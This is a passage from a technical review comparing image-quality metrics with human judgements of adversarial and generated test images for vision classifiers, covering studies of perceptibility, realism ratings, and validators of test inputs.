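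The limits do not transfer directly to standard LPIPS software either. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to human judgements, and they took the square root of the total. Their limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in Zhang and colleagues' formula with every weight set to 1.

LPIPS can still be useful for training. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to generate training images for a classifier, which then withstood all of five other attacks on the same photograph in 32.5% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained on a single conventional attack. A defence can benefit from an LPIPS limit that lets through some visible changes, but a certificate based on that limit would be wrong about each of those changes.

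Later work has been more cautious. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 full-reference metrics image by image on unrestricted attacks, and even the best metric's rank correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacks on programs that detect AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 and an SSIM of 0.85 for changes of up to 8 grey levels. It presents these scores as evidence of low measured distortion but does not call the changes imperceptible. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality scores for its attack because single metrics can disagree on adversarial images. A tester would still need to set a limit for each score or find a rule for combining them.

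### Equal limits, unequal visibility

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks on models that take both images and text. Each attack could change any pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Share picked as altered | Average L2 change at the same limit |
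|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 |

All four attacks met the same L∞ limit, yet people picked AnyAttack's images more than twice as often as M-Attack's. L2 does better than L∞ because it separates the two conspicuous attacks from the other two. But it ranks SSA-CWA above AnyAttack, while people clearly ranked them the other way around.

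The percentages can rank the attacks, but they don't measure how often people would notice any of them. Participants were told that exactly half of the images were altered, when all of them were. Because everyone had to pick 20 out of 40, the four percentages must average 50%, however faint or obvious the changes are.

A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues does provide such a rate. Participants saw 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 mixed with 25 untouched ones, without the originals for comparison, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. When pixel changes were limited to 16 levels, they identified 42% of the altered images and correctly labelled 98% of the untouched ones as clean. At a limit of 8 levels, the figures were 27% and 93%. This task is closer to a test of realism than the side-by-side designs are, and the results suggest that many altered images pass for ordinary photographs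 even when people are looking for signs of tampering.

The visibility of changes at a given limit also varies between experiments. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared altered photographs of faces with the originals, side by side, and did no better than chance at a limit of 4 levels. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed 11% of changes at that limit. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people detected most of them. The photographs, attacks and viewing conditions all differed, and any of these could explain the different results. A claim that changes of 4 levels are invisible is therefore incomplete without these details.

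### Noticing a change and naming the object

None of these experiments asked people what the picture showed. A photograph of a bear under heavy FGSM noise might score 33 on Liu and colleagues' scale, in the band labelled "annoying", while everyone who saw it could still name the bear. The image would pass tests of validity and label preservation, but passing a test of realism would depend on how noisy the system's own camera is. A tester who accepted only images that score 80 or more would reject it.

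The best metric may also depend on the purpose. SSIM predicted visibility less accurately than PSNR in both side-by-side studies, but Sharif and colleagues found that, among images with the same L2 change, those with high SSIM were more likely to keep their labels.

The choice of seeds limits the results too. Liu and colleagues removed small pictures and any with obvious flaws, and the other side-by-side studies also used photographs. The ratings therefore don't cover ambiguous seeds or handwritten digits on a black background, where SSIM and UQI behave so differently.

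The most important missing figure for a certificate is the error rate at a fixed threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to providing it because they report percentages at set limits, but these are percentages of answers, not images. If 27% of answers were "different", each image may have looked different to about one viewer in four, or about a quarter of the images may have looked different to everyone. A tester could remove the obvious images only in the second case.

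The correlations allow only a rough estimate. Suppose that the metric's scores and the human ratings both follow bell curves with a linear correlation of r. Suppose also that the half of the images with the lower ratings is unacceptable, and that the tester accepts the half with the better metric scores. The false acceptance rate is then

½ − arcsin(r)/π.

With the correlations from Liu and colleagues' data, this gives 23% for SSIM, 16% for PSNR and 6% for A2SM. The real rates could be higher or lower, depending on where the cutoff falls and how the scores are distributed. Liu's and Fezza's groups have both published their ratings, so a tester who has chosen a cutoff could count the errors directly.

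## Experiments with human raters: recoloured and regenerated images

Unrestricted attacks put no limit on how much the pixels change. They may recolour a wall or have a diffusion model redraw the whole scene, and they succeed if the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. Many papers on these attacks either don't check image quality or rely on metrics alone. Fazlija and colleagues had people rate images from six of these attacks and compared the ratings with metric scores.

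### Six attacks and 346 raters

The seeds were 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing one object, with no watermarks, filters or other visible editing. The attacks had to fool a version of the widely used ResNet-50 classifier that had been trained to resist changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel value.

Three attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, trying up to 1,000 shifts. cAdv gives misleading hints to a network that adds colour to pictures. Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region using colour schemes taken from real photographs. The other three attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges slightly and deforms the background, and ACA produces a new picture only loosely based on the seed.

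Raters recruited online first had to pass a colour-vision test and spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then saw 50 random originals and 50 random images from one attack, one at a time, and rated them from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They also saw six images used as attention checks, of which three were heavily corrupted and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of these checks. For SemanticAdv, they invited 128 people and kept 74. Across all six attacks, they kept 346 people, who gave 34,600 ratings.

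Raters had to count unnatural colouring as a modification, even a plain conversion to greyscale, but they did not have to name the object. The ratings therefore measure how closely an image resembles an unedited photograph. A sharp greyscale picture of a lizard should get a low score, though it might be a good test for a system that uses security cameras.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test can show that two averages differ by more than chance would explain, but it cannot show that they are the same. Suppose a small study finds that altered images score 0.5 points below the originals, with a standard error of 0.4. That difference is not significant, so a careless researcher might call the attack imperceptible. Studies with fewer participants are more likely to produce this result.

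An ordinary significance test assumes that the two averages are equal, whereas an equivalence test assumes that they differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points. To claim equivalence, the researcher must use two one-sided tests to rule out a gap above 0.2 and a gap below −0.2. In the small study, the researcher cannot claim that the images are equivalent, because the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.16 to 1.16, which extends past 0.2.

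Fazlija and colleagues based the margin on their first three experiments. They drew millions of random groups of 50 raters and recorded each group's average rating for the unaltered photographs. In the experiment with the most variation, this average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, so the choice of raters alone can shift it by nearly 0.2. The margin is a reasonable allowance for measurement error, but it does not establish how much visible tampering a tester can accept.

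Passing the test would not certify individual images either. Suppose the originals average 0.9. If 5% of the altered images scored −2 and the rest scored as well as the originals, the gap between the two averages would be only 0.05 × 2.9, or 0.145. With enough raters, the attack would pass even though one image in twenty was an obvious fake.

None of the six attacks came close to passing:

| Attack | Seeds on which it fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, originals | Gap |
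|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that two averages differ, but the smallest gap here is more than five times the margin. A later version of the study added a seventh attack, designed to fool many classifiers at once. Its images scored −0.52, against 0.49 for the originals, and also failed the test. The attack had fooled the robust classifier on only 108 images.

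People were also less sure about the real photographs in the AdvPP and ACA experiments. The photographs' average rating fell to 0.59 with AdvPP and 0.72 with ACA. The rating of an unaltered photograph therefore depends partly on the fakes shown with it, and a tester who wants an absolute threshold for realism has to allow for this. Raters spent about eight seconds on each image in these two experiments and about six in the others.

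The robust classifier probably made the attacks look worse. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the recolouring was stronger than in the examples published with the original attacks. They suggest that those examples may have been hand-picked, or that attacks must make larger changes to fool a robust classifier. The averages may therefore be too pessimistic for attacks on an ordinary network.

### Did the metrics rank the attacks backwards?

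The researchers also compared each attack's set of images with the set of originals, using seven measures based on features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Three of them, the Fréchet, kernel and sliced Wasserstein distances, measure how far apart the two sets are. The other four depend on which images are neighbours. For example, precision is the share of altered images that lie close to at least one original, and recall is the share of originals that lie close to at least one altered image. To combine the seven measures, the researchers gave each attack points for its rank on each one. In the published totals, first place earns five points and last place earns none.

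The table lists the attacks from best to worst, as judged by human raters. Each image count is the attack's success rate multiplied by the 2,966 seeds. For both distances, lower is supposed to be better.

| Attack | Human average | Images, approx. | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Combined points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 14 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 16 |
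| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 17 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 18 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | 29 |

NCF has the worst average rating from human raters but by far the best combined score. The Fréchet distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the opposite order from the human raters. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely on objective metrics alone.

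However, the ranking by Fréchet distance may instead be due to differences in the number of images. The Fréchet distance is biased upward for small sets, and NCF has about eleven times as many images as AdvPP. The rank correlation between image count and Fréchet distance is −0.83, so the ranking is close to what this bias alone would produce.

The bias could even explain why the order is reversed. An attack that makes bolder changes tends to fool the classifier more often, which gives it a larger set of images and therefore a lower Fréchet distance. Among these six attacks, the success rate and the human average have a rank correlation of −0.83. The distance could therefore rank the most conspicuous attacks highest even if it carried no information about how the images look.

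Estimating the Fréchet distance for an infinitely large set of images corrects the bias that comes from using a finite set. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) lists this estimate beside the ordinary distance. For image generators, which can produce as many pictures as a researcher wants, the two differ by only about 3 to 6 points on scores from about 300 to 1,300. Fazlija and colleagues used that paper's software but report only the uncorrected distance, on sets as small as 240 images, where the bias should be much larger.

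To test how much this matters, someone could measure the Fréchet distance between the untouched seeds of each attack's successful images and the full collection. AdvPP's 240 seeds are all real photographs, so any distance would come from their number and selection. The researchers have published the images, so anyone can run this check.

The kernel distance is informative here because its usual estimator does not have this bias, and it does not show the reversal. It ranks SemanticAdv and AdvPP best, and its ranking has a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human ranking. With six attacks, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The kernel distance also ranks NCF above ACA and DiffAttack, although people rated both of those higher, so it cannot replace human raters.

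Another problem with the combined score is that ranks ignore the size of a difference. NCF comes first on precision with 0.999, and DiffAttack gets one point less with 0.997. A Fréchet distance of 548 instead of 147 also lowers the combined score by one point. Precision barely separates the attacks, since even the worst one scores 0.958.

The human result is therefore much better supported than the comparison with metrics. People could tell that the images had been altered even when the images scored well as a set. To show that the metrics rank attacks backwards, someone would have to repeat the comparison with equal numbers of images made from the same seeds.

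Fazlija and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the images one at a time. Its average ratings ranked the attacks much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But it gave negative ratings to only 29% of AdvPP's images and 61% of ACA's, compared with at least 89% for each of the other four attacks. People also found AdvPP and ACA among the hardest to detect. Rating a full set of 2,966 images cost about $5, against $293 for a study with human raters. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

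### Scores for individual images

To accept or reject single images, a tester needs a metric that ranks images made by the same tool. In an appendix, Fazlija and colleagues scored each altered image against its seed with 15 full-reference metrics and compared the scores with the image's average rating. TOPIQ, a learned metric that uses a network's high-level features to weight local distortions by importance, performed best overall.

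| Attack | Ratings per altered image | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 | Worst of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.46 | TOPIQ, 0.46 | SSIM, 0.07 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 | TOPIQ, 0.27 | complex wavelet SSIM, 0.01 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.06 | PieAPP, 0.17 | VIF, −0.09 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.13 | PSNR, 0.15 | WaDIQaM, 0.03 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 | TOPIQ, 0.14 | complex wavelet SSIM, 0.04 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 | TOPIQ, 0.10 | complex wavelet SSIM, −0.16 |

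TOPIQ exceeds 0.3 only for SemanticAdv. Complex wavelet SSIM, which Wang and Bovik recommended for slightly shifted images, ranks last on all three diffusion attacks.

With correlations this low, a threshold is nearly useless. The bell-curve formula used earlier for pixel noise gives a false acceptance rate of about 40% at a correlation of 0.3, compared with 50% for accepting images by coin toss.

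Noisy ratings account for some of the weak correlations. The second column gives the number of ratings divided by the number of images that people rated. NCF images have fewer than two ratings each on average, so an image's score depends heavily on who happened to see it. If a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from the images and the rest from the raters, a metric with a true correlation of 0.9 would show a correlation of only about 0.49 for NCF and about 0.76 for AdvPP, which has more than ten ratings per image. The actual correlation for AdvPP is 0.10, so under that assumption noisy ratings explain only a small part of the result.

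A larger problem is that the metrics compared each image with its seed, which the raters did not see. ACA might replace a photograph of a lizard with a convincing picture of a different lizard. A rater could reasonably call it real, while every full-reference metric would show a large change. Conversely, some unaltered ImageNet photographs look edited, and a nearly perfect copy of one would get a high metric score and a low human rating.

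The published data would allow a fairer test. Raters also scored the original images, so a researcher could subtract each altered image's average rating from its original's and check whether the metrics predict the drop. These differences would also be noisy, though, because each image has so few ratings.

### Painted patterns on cars

Some attacks work in the physical world. For example, a pattern painted on a car can stop a vision system from recognising the car. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 such attacks. Twenty of the papers presenting them claimed that their patterns were natural or stealthy, and 11 of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim.

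To test such claims, Li and colleagues rendered cars in a driving simulator with five attack patterns, with ordinary decorative paint, and with no pattern. They varied the background, lighting, viewing angle and distance, which gave 2,688 images. On a university campus, 126 recruits viewed images for 2.5 seconds each, without a reference image, and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. Each image received at least ten ratings. The unpatterned cars averaged 3.93, and the highest-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77.

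Changing the viewing conditions raised a pattern's naturalness rating by up to 35%, with higher ratings at greater distances and in brighter light. An attack called UPC looked more natural than one called AdvCam overall, but the order reversed at some angles and at a distance of 10 metres. UPC's pattern showed a bird, and replacing it with a cat raised the rating by 8%. A metric that measures only the size of a change cannot capture why one subject looks more natural on a car than another.

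The rank correlations with human ratings were again low for existing metrics:

| Metric | Simulated cars | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| BRISQUE, trained on these ratings | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, trained on these ratings | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues' own metric, trained on these ratings | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM's lead may be partly due to distance. When a car is farther away, its pattern covers fewer pixels, which tends to raise SSIM, and people also rate the car as more natural. SSIM could therefore seem to measure how natural a pattern looks when it mostly reflects the pattern's size in the picture.

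Li and colleagues' own metric is trained on the ratings and on eye-tracking records of where people looked. On the simulated images, it does only slightly better than a plain network trained on the same ratings, so most of the improvement there comes from training on relevant data. All the trained metrics did much worse on 504 photographs taken outside the simulator. Although the attacked objects were still cars, moving from rendered pictures to photographs removed much of the gain. Retraining had also helped with pixel noise only for the kinds of change in the training data.

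### Using a generator's prediction error

A generative model learns from huge numbers of images, so it might provide a better standard of naturalness than any quality metric. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested this idea on 25 openly available image and video generators. Fukiage added random noise to each picture, had the model predict the noise or a related quantity, and averaged the prediction error, called the loss, over 20 noise patterns and 50 or 100 noise levels. Training lowers the loss on typical images, so a high loss might mean that a picture looks unnatural.

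Fukiage made two sets of image pairs in which the alteration rearranged parts of the picture without adding or deleting objects. For the first, Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth vertically in 140 photographs of faces and presented each face both upright and upside down, for 280 pairs. The second had 288 pairs of rendered scenes, with the shadows or reflections of two objects swapped or the lighting on one object reversed. After screening for inconsistent answers, 143 raters remained for the faces and 105 for the scenes. They rated one image at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions describing the kind of alteration to look for. Face images received an average of 36 ratings each, and scene images 26.

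The loss for a single image was almost useless. Depending on the set, the median correlation between loss and perceived unnaturalness across the 25 models ranged from −0.20 to 0.24. This fits Theis's argument that a model's probability for an image does not measure realism. Fukiage then subtracted the original's loss from the altered image's loss and compared the result with the drop in human ratings:

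| Measure | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 25 generators | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Median of five full-reference metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Median of five no-reference metrics, including BRISQUE and NIQE | 0.09 | 0.01 |

These are linear correlations. The figure of 0.75 is high largely because people find flipped features far more disturbing in an upright face than in an upside-down one. Within each orientation or type of scene, the medians fall to 0.41 for faces and 0.27 for scenes.

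The faces show especially clearly what a full-reference metric fails to measure. Turning both the original and the altered face upside down leaves MSE and PSNR unchanged, because every pixel difference keeps its size. Yet the alteration lowered people's ratings about 2.5 times as much in upright faces as in inverted ones, a difference that no function of PSNR could predict.

The method depends on keeping the picture's overall texture and complexity nearly constant. Fukiage also tried five of the generators on CSIQ, a standard collection of damaged photographs. The loss changed in the direction expected from human ratings for added noise, but in the wrong direction for blur, compression and reduced contrast, because smoother pictures are easier to predict. Deleting a shadow also lowered the loss, although it made the scene physically impossible. A test generator that smooths its images could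 therefore get a better score while making them less natural. The study does not set a threshold or measure error rates at one, so it cannot yet support a certificate.

### Why the correlations are so much lower

For small pixel changes, PSNR had rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.89 with human ratings, partly because the attacks were run at several strengths. Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack at a single setting, and most of the resulting images were plainly altered, which left little variation for a metric to predict. Ratings for cAdv, for example, averaged −1.67 on a scale whose lowest score is −2.

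The amount of change is also a poor guide to whether a scene is plausible. Turning a beige wall green may alter half the pixels in a photograph without making anyone suspicious, while turning a person's face green looks wrong at once, even though it alters far fewer pixels. Adding more noise, by contrast, nearly always makes an image look worse.

The correlations are also lower because the raters did not see the originals and each image received few ratings. Fukiage's experiment largely removes both causes, since it has dozens of ratings per image and compares each altered picture's rating with that of its original. The full-reference metrics still reached median correlations of only 0.10 and 0.25. Because that experiment used different images and kinds of alteration, it cannot show how much of the drop from 0.9 comes from the narrower range of damage in Fazlija and colleagues' study. But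 it shows that better ratings alone would not make these metrics match human judgments well when the damage lies in how the parts of a picture fit together.

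## Studies of test generators: metric scores and human verdicts on validity

Someone who runs a test generator wants to know what share of its failures are valid images with a known label. Ratings of visibility or realism do not measure this. Some researchers have judged generator output with a metric alone, and others have asked people whether they can read the images. One project used both and measured how well image-comparison metrics predict people's verdicts.

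### Ranking generators by LPIPS

Mzoughi and colleagues compared four generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepHunter makes small edits to an image's pixels, brightness and geometry. DeepFault finds the neurons most closely linked to wrong answers and alters the image to activate them. AdvGAN trains a network that adds misleading noise in a single pass, and SINVAD searches a latent space. The researchers started from 1,000 correctly classified seeds per dataset. They measured naturalness by the average LPIPS distance between seeds and generated images, and counted a lower distance as more natural. The success rate in the table is the share of generated images that the network misclassified.

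| Generator | MNIST: success | LPIPS | CIFAR-10: success | LPIPS | ImageNet: success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 38% | 0.45 | 6% | 0.23 | 2% | 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1% | 0.17 | 90% | 0.61 | 43% | 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99% | 0.12 | 84% | 0.29 | 32% | 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89% | 0.29 | 80% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.94 |

SINVAD's perfect success rate on ImageNet came from invalid images, some of them entirely black, because its generative model could not handle large photographs. Its LPIPS of 0.94, more than twice the next highest value, shows the failure, but almost any other check would too. The average pixel change was infinite, which ordinary black images cannot cause, so the tool's output probably also contained numerical errors.

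The smaller differences are much harder to interpret. AdvGAN scores 0.30 on ImageNet and DeepHunter scores 0.22, but without human labels nobody can tell how many unreadable images, if any, each set contains.

LPIPS scores also improve when a tool changes its seed images less. DeepFault changes MNIST digits so little that only one in a hundred is misclassified, and it has the second-best score. A tool that returned every seed unchanged would score 0, the best possible. DeepHunter's good result on ImageNet may have a similar cause, since 98% of its images exposed no fault. If the average covers all of its images, the other 2% could have changed far more than the average.

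Mzoughi and colleagues report that tools with higher success rates tend to produce less natural images. On ImageNet, ranking the tools from highest to lowest success rate gives exactly the same order as ranking them from least to most natural. But on MNIST, AdvGAN has both the highest success rate and the lowest LPIPS, and the rank correlation between success and LPIPS is −0.4. Both results are weak evidence because they compare only four tools.

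The researchers also warn that other measures, including quality metrics such as UQI, might contradict their ranking, because each captures a different aspect of naturalness. This is plausible, since PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS performed differently across rating experiments.

### Neuron coverage and naturalness

DeepXplore and DLFuzz are designed to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, asked whether this produces better tests. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards even activity across a layer, and varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000. This gave them 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

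The researchers measured naturalness with the Fréchet Inception Distance and the Inception Score. The Inception Score is high when a classification network assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole set covers many classes. They left MNIST out of this part because both measures depend on features of photographs, which left four networks, tested on CIFAR-10 or on pictures from a driving camera. Using these four networks, two attacks, four definitions of an active neuron and two measures, they calculated 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness. Only one was strongly positive, and 44 were negative.

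This is a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of a good test suite, but it is weaker evidence about how the images look, since it rests on the two scores alone. A suite of 100 images is a very small sample for a Fréchet distance. The distance also rises as the altered images move away from the originals, so the negative correlations may mostly mean that activating more neurons takes a bigger change. The Inception Score relies on a network's confidence, which can be near 100% for images that people cannot recognise.

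### What people made of the failures

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to assess failures from five generators. The study used 100 MNIST images and 100 SVHN (house number) images from each generator, plus 20 ImageNet images from each one except DeepJanus. Every digit image was generated from a seed image of a 5, and every ImageNet image from a seed image of a pizza. Two people assessed each image. For MNIST, they chose the digit it showed or "not a handwritten digit", and the other datasets had similar options. The researchers excluded an image if one person named a class and the other rejected it.

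| Generator | MNIST: valid | Label kept | House numbers: valid | Label kept | ImageNet: valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

The "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that still showed the seed's class. Like SINVAD, Feature Perturbations uses a generative model, but it alters the output of the model's early layers. SINVAD used a stronger generative model for ImageNet here than in Mzoughi and colleagues' comparison, which may be why people found some of its images valid.

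DLFuzz's light noise produced the most consistently valid images, which fits the idea that a small enough change is safe. DeepXplore changed its images more and made some of them invalid. Riccio and Tonella suggest that tools of this type should stop altering an image once its distance from the seed passes a limit. DeepXplore and DLFuzz either have no such limit or apply one to each step separately, so small changes can add up to a large one.

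The 50% for DLFuzz on house numbers looks odd, since faint noise should rarely turn one digit into another. The surveys included no unaltered house numbers for comparison, only generated images and one easy check question. These pictures are small and blurry, so people might have misread many of the originals too.

The answer sheet is also biased towards "valid". Someone who picked at random among ten digits and "not a handwritten digit" would call an image valid ten times out of eleven, and two such people would both do so 83% of the time. The check question and a rule admitting only workers with good records reduce the risk of random answering but do not remove it.

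Maryam and colleagues asked 364 people to judge failures from three types of generative model: variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. They ran each model on digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy bear. In the runs that began with the larger change to the latent vector, the generators produced 1,104 misclassified images. Both raters called 687 of these images (62%) valid, but only 363 (33%) were valid and still showed the intended class.

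A method's success depended heavily on the subject of the images. The diffusion model produced 63 usable tests from 73 recorded failures on pizza, but only 4 from 95 on house numbers.

These percentages are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because Maryam and colleagues included images in the total even when the raters disagreed about them, so these images lower a generator's percentage. Counted the same way, Riccio and Tonella's 90% for SINVAD on house numbers would fall to 67%.

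Starting with a change ten times smaller did not reliably give more valid images. For teddy bears, all three models did better with the larger starting change. But the search doubles its step whenever it gets stuck, so a small start can still end in a large change, and the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether small changes are safer.

### Validators that rebuild the image

Asking people about every failure is slow, so researchers have built automatic validators. DAIV and SelfOracle train a VAE to compress and rebuild the training images of the system under test, and they reject any new image that the VAE rebuilds badly.

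SelfOracle measures an image's rebuilding error and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold. To set the threshold, it fits a gamma curve, a lopsided bell shape, to the errors on the training images. Riccio and Tonella chose a threshold that only 0.01% of ordinary images would exceed. This limits how many ordinary images SelfOracle rejects, but not how many invalid images it accepts, because the threshold is calculated without any invalid images.

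Dola and colleagues used a check called DAIV. Its VAE predicts an average and a variance for each pixel, which together give a fidelity score. DAIV then picks the threshold that best separates the training images from a second set of images from outside the task. For MNIST, the second set is pictures of clothing, and a threshold chosen to separate digits from clothing may not separate readable digits from unreadable ones.

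The counts from Riccio and Tonella's study show how each validator did on the images where both raters agreed:

| Dataset and validator | Invalid images accepted | Valid images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DAIV | 19 of 19 | 138 of 459 |
| MNIST, SelfOracle | 19 of 19 | 60 of 459 |
| House numbers, DAIV | 30 of 70 | 78 of 296 |
| House numbers, SelfOracle | 41 of 70 | 47 of 296 |
| ImageNet, either one | 6 of 6 | 0 of 64 |

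Most of the rejections behind the apparent partial success on house numbers come from one generator, DeepJanus, which redraws the numbers in black and white, unlike anything in the training data. DAIV rejected all 76 of its images and SelfOracle rejected 75, although people could read 46 of the 76. People called 40 of the other four generators' images invalid. SelfOracle accepted all 40, and DAIV rejected 10, all from DeepXplore. DAIV rejected about 60% of DeepXplore's house numbers whether people called them invalid (10 of 16) or valid (31 of 52).

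On DeepXplore's digits, DAIV's verdicts matched people's on only 10 of 93 images. A later test on a smaller sample put its accuracy at 0.102. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 readable digits, presumably because DeepXplore had disturbed their black backgrounds, and accepted all 18 unreadable ones. Reversing every verdict would have given 89% accuracy. DAIV possibly accepted the unreadable images because some are almost uniformly black, and a VAE trained on digits with black backgrounds can reconstruct those easily. Theis described the same weakness in models that assign high probabilities to flat images.

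Dola and colleagues' estimate that 42% of generated tests were invalid may be much too high, because it came from DAIV. In Riccio and Tonella's data, DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 digits, though people could read all 99.

On ImageNet, the validators have the opposite problem. A VAE trained on so many different photographs learns to reconstruct almost any texture or edge, so it can also reconstruct a patchwork of them that looks like no real object.

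### Image-comparison metrics as validators

*An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024) tested whether image-comparison metrics can separate valid images from invalid ones. Its tool, HiL-TV, compares an original image with an altered version and classifies the alteration as acceptable or unacceptable. A shorter paper, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), presents the same tool.

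Ghobari used 13 metrics, including MSE, PSNR, SSIM and VIF. The others compare textures, brightness histograms, segmented regions or the features of a trained network, except for one, which is the reconstruction error of a VAE.

The first dataset came from a company that inspects power equipment and wanted to test its system for Canadian weather. The company had 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea. A diffusion model added rain, fog and snow to each photograph at three strengths, giving 7,623 pairs of original and altered images, of which 54% were valid. The second dataset was public and had 1,273 pairs of tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, altered in eight ways, of which only 16% were valid.

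The next table gives each metric's linear correlation with the valid or invalid label. The accuracy column is a rough estimate, not a result from the thesis. It assumes that the scores of valid and invalid pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and that the tester sets the threshold halfway between the two averages.

| Metric | Power equipment: correlation | Estimated accuracy alone | CIFAR-10: correlation |
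|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of network features | 0.78 | 89% | 0.21 |
| VIF | 0.70 | 84% | 0.12 |
| Distance between network features | −0.58 | 76% | 0.16 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 74% | 0.16 |
| PSNR | 0.47 | 70% | 0.10 |
| MSE | −0.23 | as PSNR | −0.10 |
| VAE rebuilding error | 0.02 | 51% | 0.21 |

MSE and PSNR rank images identically, so they work equally well as thresholds. MSE seems much worse only because the comparison uses linear correlation.

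On the power equipment images, the best metrics are good indicators of validity. VIF does better than SSIM, as it did in the original tests on damaged photographs. But the test conditions favoured the metrics, because all the alterations were weather effects from one program at set strengths, and heavier snow hides more of the equipment. Nobody searched for images that would fool the system under test.

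Ghobari then trained four standard classifiers on combinations of the metrics. The best classifier used PSNR and the two feature measures, and it was 90.3% accurate. That is barely above the estimate for cosine similarity alone, so the other metrics may add little to the best single one. About 9% of the pairs the classifier accepted were invalid. Based on the published figures, it must have accepted between 11% and 15% of the invalid pairs. These results may be optimistic because Ghobari split the data at random, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets.

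On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the four classifiers reached 84.1% to 85.8% accuracy, while rejecting every pair would have scored 83.6%. With 254 pairs in this experiment, the best classifier got only five or six more pairs right than that, and it was the best of 15 combinations of metrics. This is hardly evidence that the metrics work on these pictures. Two of the correlations also have the wrong sign, since pairs with a larger feature distance or a larger rebuilding error were slightly more likely to be valid.

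Ghobari attributes the weaker correlations to the low resolution of the pictures. The small share of valid pairs also lowers a correlation, but not by enough to explain the difference. If cosine similarity separated valid from invalid pairs as well as it did for the power equipment, its correlation would fall only from 0.78 to about 0.68, and it was 0.21. The variety of alterations may be part of the reason, since one threshold has to work for all eight.

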